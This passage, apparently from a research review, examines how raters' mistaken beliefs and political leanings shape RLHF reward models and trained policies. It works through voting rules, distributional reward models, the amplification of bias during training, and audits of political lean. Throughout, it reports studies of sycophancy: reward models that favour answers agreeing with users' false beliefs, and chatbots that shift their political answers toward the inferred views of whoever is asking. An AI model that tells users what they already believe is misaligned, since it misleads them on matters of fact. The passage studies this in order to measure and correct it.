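In the last row, the reward model scores B above A, although 65% of the raters who compared A and B directly chose A. B, the correct answer, scores higher only because of which other answers the developer happened to sample. Sampling two badly written answers with the false figure would instead raise A's average to 82% and leave B's at 35%.

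Such near-duplicates are common in preference data because a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit that gives an answer less weight when there are more answers similar to it. In a test with language models as raters, adding near-duplicates changed the ordinary fit significantly more than the weighted one. But the method needs a measure of similarity, and two answers that differ only in the inflation figure could count as near-duplicates. The proof also assumes that every rater gives similar scores to similar texts, an assumption that would fail for raters who care about that figure.

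Other voting rules lead to different results. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, without using scores. In the last row of the table, A beats every other answer 65% of the time, so without a penalty this method would always give A. A developer's choice of voting rule can decide whether users get the true or the false figure, even though neither rule uses any information about inflation.

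The Borda count also favors compromises that few raters strongly dislike. An answer that puts inflation "somewhere between 2% and 6%" could do well with both groups because it avoids the dispute.

These results assume that every answer can have its own score. In a real reward model, one set of parameters produces all the scores, so a label on one prompt affects scores on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can rank A above B even when every rater prefers B. For the same reason, raters' mistaken belief about inflation might change the scores of answers about savings or wages that no rater judged.

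### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(rater chooses A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, so it can represent one group that rates an answer highly and another that rates it poorly.

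The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. For the first version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that the combined data mixed two standards.

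A developer can also use the distribution cautiously, ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The second version did so for 32% when it ranked answers by average score, but for 13% when it used the low score. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

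Caution works less well for disputed facts. In the inflation example, the larger group dislikes the true figure and the smaller group dislikes the false one, so both answers have wide distributions. A cautious rule might then select an answer that gives no figure.

Later work has addressed several technical problems with these models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. For example, a 65% preference rate fits a difference in means of 0.385 with a combined standard deviation of 1, but it also fits a difference of 3.85 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show the absolute size of the disagreement.

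Fang and colleagues address this by adding two labels per answer, which indicate whether it exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, a normal curve for its quality would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Fang and colleagues used other reward models and language-model judges to get these labels cheaply. A judge that also treated 6% as the correct inflation rate would place answer A too high on the scale.

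Newer models can represent distributions with several peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this by assigning a probability to each rating in a fixed set. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues adapt a technique from image generators. Their model starts with random noise and turns it into a score in small steps. Repeating this 32 times for the same answer gives 32 scores that approximate the distribution.

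Wang and colleagues also examined a dataset in which several raters scored each answer from 0 to 4. These raters disagreed about correctness nearly as often as about helpfulness. Their correctness scores differed by at least 2 points for 42% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high scores. For helpfulness, the figures were 43% and 24%.

The model detected some of this disagreement. It predicted a distribution of correctness scores with two peaks for 62% of the answers that had received both low and high ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the answers on which raters differed by at most 1 point, so two peaks are only weak evidence of a real dispute. On tasks with objectively correct answers, leaving out the 30% of decisions the model was least certain about raised its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

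Repeated labels from the same person would give better evidence of separate groups. Suppose each rater judges two pairs of answers that differ over the same inflation claim. With the two groups in the example, a random rater has a 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 47.5% chance of choosing the false answer both times. If all raters were alike and chose it 65% of the time, the chance would be 42%. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can reveal the different types of rater in a population, while one comparison cannot. Even then, the developer would not know which group is right.

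### How training amplifies the gap

The policy can end up giving the false answer much more often than raters chose it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this effect for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Their main theorem applies to any behavior. With β, the strength of optimization, in place of 1/τ, the first section's formula for the ideal policy becomes, for two answers,

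final odds of A = starting odds of A × exp(β × score gap)

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and the gap is 0.62, the policy gives the false answer 65% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 5. Informed raters would have produced a gap of −0.85, which would lower those figures to 30% and about 1%.

For many possible answers, let g be 1 if an answer contains the false claim and 0 if it does not, and let r be the answer's score. The theorem is

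change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr), and both Z and the covariance are calculated over the starting model's answers. In words, training makes the false claim more common exactly when answers that contain it tend to have larger values of exp(βr). In the two-answer example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.214 and Z is 1.43, so the share of false answers rises by 0.15, from 50% to 65%.

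When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score, but when β is large, a few very high-scoring answers can determine it. Suppose every answer with the false claim scores 1, while 95% of the correct answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. If the policy starts out giving each kind of answer half the time, the false claim's share rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2, because the policy gives the correct answers that score 3 much more often at the higher β.

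Some systems use the reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-N). In the inflation example, the false answer wins if at least one sample is A. If the two answers start out equally likely, this happens 97% of the time with five samples, even if the gap between their scores is only 0.01.

### From raters' choices to the reward

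Shapira and colleagues also ask what in the labels makes a reward model favor agreement. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and "mixed pairs" of one answer that agrees with the user (y₁) and one that corrects the user (y₀). The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P(y₁ beats y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ beats y₀)))

over mixed pairs of the starting model's answers. If the user in the inflation example believes the 6% figure and the only answers are A and B, then B = 0.62.

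If one set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all the raters' choice rates, B equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. In that case, a positive B means that weak optimization will increase sycophancy. Because B averages log-odds, a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many mild ones. For example, suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 70% of their comparisons, but the tenth wins only one in 10,000. B is then −0.16, even though agreeing answers win 63% of comparisons overall.

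A pool with several groups often has no set of scores that fits every pair. In the table above, for example, A beats B, B easily beats the badly written answers, and yet A does no better against those answers than against B. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit for such cases:

difference in average scores ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted choice rates for mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted rates for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the rates lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the last term is 0.31. With a bias of 0.62, agreeing answers would then still score at least 0.31 higher on average.

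### Two patterns of bias

A pool of raters can favor the same claim regardless of what the user believes, or favor whichever claim the user makes. The table shows hypothetical rates at which raters might choose answer A, which says 6%, under each pattern.

| The user's view | Raters lean toward 6% | Raters reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 65% | 50% |
| Inflation was 6% | 65% | 65% |
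| Inflation was 2.6% | 65% | 35% |

A policy trained on the first pattern gives everyone the same false figure. Any political lean in a reward model would be a bias of this kind, which the next section covers. A policy trained on the second pattern tells users what they already believe, so its answers may look balanced when averaged over users. Shapira and colleagues analyze the second pattern and note that B can be positive for prompts that express opposite views on the same topic.

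Raters may reward agreement out of politeness or because they share the user's belief. If shared beliefs matter much, agreement should win more often when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture. Suppose the users in the inflation example hold the same beliefs as the raters, in the same proportions, and reveal them in their prompts. If independent raters label the answers, they choose A 65% of the time, whatever the user believes. The answer that agrees with the user therefore wins 65% of the time when the user believes the 6% figure and 35% of the time when the user does not.

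If users label the answers to their own prompts, those who believe the 6% figure choose A 80% of the time, and the others choose B 70% of the time. Both groups now usually choose the answer that agrees with them. The overall rate for A is still 65%, so a developer who looked only at the total would see no change. But the reward model receives the prompts as input and can learn to favor answers that agree with the user, even though each person only followed their own belief.

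Independent raters would weaken this effect but would not remove the pool's lean toward 6%. In the example, they would also make answers worse for users who know the official figure, because those users would have favored the correct answer if they had rated the answers themselves. Independent labeling would also help little if raters reward agreement mainly because it seems kind or polite. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, which would require having both users and independent raters label the same prompts and answers.

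### How often do reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models give higher scores to agreement with the user. They took factual questions from a sycophancy test and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user asked a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and then suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

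For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The supportive answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

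The reward models favored correction for most prompts. The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could have made the answers more encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, including one that asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

The researchers then used best-of-N with answers from a different model, which was not instructed to agree or to correct. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This shows that the score gap is not limited to the artificial answers used to measure it. The source of the gap is unclear from this experiment, because the researchers did not examine the raters' labels or beliefs.

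They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward. This is consistent with the theory, but it comes from only one pair of models. All the models in these experiments were open and fairly small, while commercial developers often use larger reward models and private data.

### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

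λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its other answers. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

If the user in the inflation example believes the 6% figure, λ is 0.62. The penalty cancels the score gap, so the policy gives the false answer 50% of the time, as the starting model did. A larger penalty would lower that rate but would also move the policy further from the one the raters' labels support.

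Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N responses less sycophantic.

To apply the penalty, a developer must detect agreement, which a model may express only through emphasis or framing, and must know that the user's belief is false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, an evaluation that labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from sycophancy. But nobody could yet label the validity of a forecast of next year's inflation.

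The penalty also addresses only one of the two patterns. If the user states no view, or already believes the official figure, answer A does not agree with a false belief, so it receives no penalty. A pool that leans toward 6% would still teach the policy to give those users the false figure.

### When the false answer does not spread

Training changes little if the starting model almost never gives the false answer. When answers either contain the claim or do not, the theorem becomes

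change in the share of false answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share, and m₁ and m₀ now refer to answers with and without the false claim. If p is close to 0, so is p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

This protection weakens as optimization becomes stronger. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer, 6%, only once in 1,000 responses, and the score gap is again 0.62. That answer's share rises to 0.2% at β = 1, 2% at β = 5 and about 33% at β = 10. Mistaken raters are therefore most likely to affect the policy on questions where the starting model is uncertain.

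The raters' error also has no effect if the reward comes from an automatic check. If a program compares each answer with the official inflation figure and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise, the score gap is −1. If both answers start out equally likely, the false answer's share falls to 27% at β = 1 and to 0.7% at β = 5. If such a system still rewarded the false answer, the developer would have to look for the fault in the check, such as an outdated table of inflation figures.

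## Does the make-up of the rater pool show in trained models?

If raters pass their beliefs and values on to a model, models trained on ratings from different groups should behave differently. In the most direct test they did, but the test measured toxicity and tone, not factual accuracy.

### How groups rated the same kinds of answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each participant rated five AI answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, gender stereotyping, and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The instructions defined helpfulness as clarity, completeness and relevance, so even that scale did not measure accuracy.

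All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a small language model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Some answers were violent or openly sexist. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

The researchers estimated how ratings varied with sex, politics and ethnicity, holding the other traits constant. The table shows the main differences as odds ratios. Its last column shows the percentage of the first group that would agree with the description if 50% of the second group did.

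| Groups compared | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share of first group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and White raters | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |

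For the first result, Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers 18% less toxic, but that figure is a difference in odds. In the example, the share who call an answer toxic falls by only 5 percentage points. Conservatives and liberals did not differ detectably in their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. The researchers measured this for toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

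α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.39 for liberals, 0.35 for White raters, 0.44 for Black raters, and 0.38 for both men and women. Even among Black raters, who agreed most, disagreement was 56% of what chance would produce. Knowing a rater's group therefore reveals little about how that person will rate a particular answer.

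### What the models learned

Ali and colleagues then trained models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), so the study shows how ratings affect a policy, not a reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers.

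Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). The judge scored each answer either 0 or 1, so the difference is about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than models trained on Black raters' feedback. On toxicity, which the judge scored on a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's (p = 0.002).

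Conservatives rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Conservatives' more generous rating cannot explain this by itself, because DPO uses only which of two answers was rated higher. The two groups probably ranked some answers differently. The judge's idea of emotional awareness may also be closer to liberals', in which case the scores show that the models differ but not which is better.

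The p-values probably make these results look more certain than they are. All seven models in a comparison learned from the same two sets of ratings, so they are not seven independent tests of liberals against conservatives. Each participant also rated five randomly drawn answers, so the two groups judged partly different material, and chance differences in that material could push all seven models in the same direction. The samples were also small, with only 208 conservative or rather conservative participants, who could have supplied at most 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness.

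The researchers also gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as mathematics, science and history. Models trained on liberals' ratings did better in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. On average, they were 0.1 percentage points less accurate. This suggests the choice of raters did not affect the models' general knowledge. But the raters had not judged factual claims, and MMLU does not focus on questions where liberals and conservatives expect different answers.

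### Larger effects from how developers use the ratings

The methods used to record and combine ratings affected the models' toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The table shows how much training on all raters' toxicity ratings lowered the models' toxicity scores.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
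| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than keeping only the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since keeping only unanimous answers removes about 85% of them. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer, probably because averaging preserves more information about how strongly people objected.

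The training method mattered even more. In models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020.

These comparisons do not show which method would limit belief bias, because a method that learns more from raters' judgments of toxicity could also learn more from their mistakes about inflation.

Preference data designed to shift a model's politics can have a much stronger effect. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built right-leaning and left-leaning preference datasets and trained language models on them with DPO. The right-leaning data moved Llama 3 8B to the right on the Political Compass, an online test of political views. The data did not come from Republican or Democratic raters, so the experiment shows only that political content in preference data can affect a model's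 answers to political questions.

### A political lean without political labels

An earlier study of reward models shows why it is unsafe to infer the raters' politics from the model's, even though researchers have repeatedly found left-leaning answers in language models and the raters seem an obvious cause.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The researchers scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

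To test whether subjective preferences caused the left lean, the researchers trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets: scientific questions, claims about people and places from Wikipedia, questions that tempt models into common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher. Larger models usually leaned further left.

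The political lean varied by topic. In the study's regression estimates, the public reward models scored left-leaning statements about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change, but scored right-leaning statements about 0.1 points higher on taxation. The truth-trained models also scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, by 0.03 points, and on the death penalty, by 0.15.

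Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean in the truth-trained models. The first was that the factual datasets contained political content. A keyword search and manual check found it in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed this material before training, and the lean remained.

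The second explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more words such as "not", a reward model could learn to penalize those words. The test for this used a very simple model that saw only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results did not match those of the larger models.

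The cause of the left lean therefore remained unclear. It appeared even though nobody had asked raters to choose between political opinions in the truth datasets. A left lean in an ordinary reward model does not show whether its raters were left-leaning or neutral, because raters could add to a lean that would have appeared without them.

The test statements are another possible cause. A language model wrote all of them, and it may have made left-leaning positions sound more natural or accurate. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for quality and relevance but warn that generated text can introduce its own biases.

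### Newer audits give a less simple picture

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, turned the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. Two of the seven, from the UltraRM and OpenAssistant projects, belong to the same sets of models that Fulay and colleagues tested.

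The reward models' scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The match was weaker for people with more extreme political views, on either side. The reward models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

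This result need not contradict a left lean, because the two studies measure different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements scores higher, while Elle compared whole distributions of answers. A reward model that scores all answers equally can do well on Elle's measure. On a question with two possible answers, such a model gives each 50%, so its alignment is a perfect 1 with a group split 50–50 but only 0.6 with a group split 90–10. Some of the groups with the closest matches may therefore just have been the most divided.

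Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word it could process as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. In one pair of models, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

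To test this, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They measured how each model ranked words related to personal achievement, such as "success", and words related to relationships, such as "friends". With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but stopped shrinking after that. In a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

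Two developers who start from different base models could thus use the same raters and the same labels and still get reward models with different values. Christian and colleagues did not measure party politics or factual beliefs, but their result matters for any comparison between rater pools, because the effect of a different base model could be mistaken for an effect of the raters.

Another problem with auditing finished chatbots is that their answers can change with the prompt's description of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. All six leaned left on three different tests when the prompt did not describe the person asking. When the prompt described a conservative Republican, the answers shifted to the right,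 and this shift was eight times as large as the shift in the other direction.

The models may infer that an unidentified person giving them a political questionnaire is on the left and adjust their answers to match. But a model that already leans left has less room to move further left, which could explain part of the asymmetry. In either case, the audit score depends partly on who the model infers is asking, so it is a poor guide to the politics of the people who rated the model's training data.

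### Where else can a lean come from?

Raters are one possible source of a model's political lean. Left-leaning raters might choose left-leaning answers because they share the values or believe the factual claims in them. The experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that a difference between groups of raters can carry over to a trained model, at least for tone.

The instructions given to raters can also affect a model's political lean. If a developer tells raters to reject answers that might offend a minority group, conservative and liberal raters who follow the rule may both choose answers that sound progressive. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats a left lean as inevitable in aligned models. It also cites research in which models took right-leaning positions on some topics, so a general left lean would not determine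 the answer to every question.

Raters can also choose only from the answers they see. If both answers to a question about immigration lean left, no choice will favor the right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that left-leaning texts were about 4.5 times as common as right-leaning ones in the preference data for OLMo 3, one of several open models it covered. That ratio alone does not show which texts were labeled as preferred, and political texts of either kind made up only 2.3% of the dataset.

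A reward model can learn something from raters' choices that the raters did not intend. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more list-like. People slightly disliked these changes overall (the average correlation between the features and their choices was −0.12), but a strong reward model favored them (+0.36).

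The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon was chosen 54% of the time. For lists and other structured formats, the figure was 66%. A reward model may treat such a feature as a sign of quality and then reward it too widely. If left-leaning answers in a dataset happened to be better organized, the reward model could similarly learn to favor their politics, even though the raters had cared only about organization. Training the policy could then amplify this preference.

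The base model may have learned a political lean before any rater was involved. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four collections of pretraining text they sampled, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.6. The factor was highest in the Pile, the collection behind the Pythia models that Fulay and colleagues used for their truth-trained reward models. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training texts closely matched the models' positions, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the match was already strong before the model learned from preference data.

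This correlation is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because it rests on only eight issues and the four pretraining collections had almost the same positions as one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would therefore have matched a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The result for Pythia was also uncertain, partly because the model often failed to give a valid answer. The evidence on base models is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned further right and moved left only after later training.

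Finally, the facts may favor one side. The statement that human activity is warming the climate is accurate, and in the United States it is more common on the left. A developer who wants accuracy would want a reward model to score it above a denial. On other questions, the facts may favor the right. Many statement pairs in such audits combine a factual claim with a policy, so one score gap can reflect both an accurate belief and a value preference.

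Changing the raters would directly address only one of these sources. Sortition, which means drawing raters by lottery so that the pool mirrors the public, would not change the instructions, the answers or the base model.

### The missing study

As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured raters' factual expectations, traced their effect on preference labels and then tested the resulting reward model. Surveys measure expectations without collecting labels. Ali and colleagues traced the effect of ratings on models, but they recorded raters' demographic traits and political orientation, not their beliefs about the facts. Fulay and colleagues tested reward models without examining the people who provided the labels.

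The closest proposal is *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which sets out five testable predictions and an audit plan but has not yet produced results. It concerns raters' mood and attention rather than their beliefs. It notes that existing preference datasets often include the time of each label but do not reliably identify the rater, so researchers cannot match labels to a person's state. The same obstacle would apply to beliefs.

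Researchers studying beliefs would have to collect their own labels. They could use some pairs of answers about last year's inflation, which they can check immediately, and others about next year's, which they can check later. The answers in each pair should differ only in the inflation figure and the advice that follows from it. Across the set, each figure should appear equally often in the longer and more confident answer. The researchers would also need pairs about recipes or grammar, where inflation beliefs should make no difference. Other pairs should differ only in values, such as whether a predictable mortgage payment matters more than the likely saving.

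The first stage would be the test suggested earlier, in which a random half of the raters see official inflation figures before they choose. The other half would read an equally long text about something unrelated, and the researchers would split each party evenly between the two groups. Raters would give probabilities for several ranges of inflation before and after reading, which would show how far the information changed their beliefs.

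Suppose that, without the information, Republicans choose the answer with the higher figure 70% of the time and Democrats 50%. In terms of Bradley–Terry scores, the parties differ by

ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.85

If informed Republicans choose that answer 45% of the time and informed Democrats 40%, the difference falls to 0.20. Correctable beliefs would then account for about three-quarters of the original party difference. The rest could come from values, expressive responding or beliefs that the information did not change.

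Smaller effects take more raters to detect. If each rater judged one pair, researchers would need about 170 raters per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 50% in how often raters choose an answer. They would need almost 1,500 per condition to detect a fall from 65% to 60%.

The next step is to train separate reward models on the labels from each party and condition, using the same pairs and the same number of labels. Each version should start from several base models, since Llama and Gemma can learn different values from identical data. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random samples of raters, to show whether a difference between two reward models comes from the rater groups or only from the particular people sampled. The comparison by Ali and colleagues could not establish this.

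A few thousand labels about inflation might have little effect on a reward model by themselves, so the researchers could mix them into a large public dataset and keep the rest of the data the same for every model. They would then test each reward model on new questions about inflation, on related subjects such as wages and savings, and on unrelated subjects such as recipes and grammar.

They should also train a reward model on inflation labels assigned by coin toss. If it still favored the higher figure, the cause would have to be the base model or the rest of the data, since random labels contain no information about raters' beliefs. If the preference appeared only with real labels and shrank when raters were informed, their beliefs would be the most likely explanation.

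A third condition could let raters check claims with AI tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) suggests that this improves labels. On questions with objective answers, people working without AI tools agreed with carefully verified labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% for a combination of language models and human curation. On subjective questions, the difference was one percentage point. But a shared tool, like shared background reading, could lead all the raters to make the same mistakes.

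The labels would probably not be the main expense. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 to judge 5,475 answers, or roughly $1.10 per answer. At that price per comparison, 10,000 comparisons in each of two conditions would cost about $22,000, although comparing two long answers would take more time.

Repeating the study after a change of president would be another test, because party supporters' inflation forecasts can reverse within months, while their values probably change much more slowly. If their labels also reversed, and so did the scores from reward models trained on those labels, it would be hard to attribute the difference between the parties' supporters to values alone.

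## How can belief bias be detected in a pool of raters?

Methods that examine only existing labels are the weakest, because it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a rater was following a mistaken belief or a preference. Stronger methods use questions with known answers, record what raters believe, or change what they believe. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
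|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Repeated or reworded items | Careless or unstable ratings | Stable mistaken beliefs |
| Audits of labeling conditions | Dates, session records, rater IDs | Labels that shift with fatigue or events | Beliefs that stay the same |
| Pairs with known answers | Questions with settled answers | Errors that favor one party or that all raters share | Mistaken forecasts |
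| Belief questions | Raters' beliefs, recorded before labeling | Labels that vary with beliefs | Whether the belief caused the choice |
| Randomized evidence | Evidence shown to a random half of raters | Labels that change when beliefs change | Beliefs that the evidence leaves unchanged |

### Consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one a person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or the scale. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, which may still be unsettled.

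A developer can distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by repeating an item later, rewording it, or swapping the order of the two answers. Different scores for an identical item suggest a non-attitude, while scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

The researchers searched PRISM for repeated items and found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers then classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't measure how common each type is in PRISM as a whole.

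Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions, and the researchers classified seven as non-attitudes. In one of these, a participant scored an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game) once at 89 and once at 15. Someone who had come to doubt the explanation could have given the same scores, but none of the four types covers a change in factual belief.

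The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited through Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of responses to these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but 7.9% of responses rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

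One participant gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a constructed preference. But someone who knows little about reactors might sincerely believe that only one request is dangerous.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

To measure each rater's inconsistency, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

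inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

The researchers then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. To simulate small labeling projects, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50.

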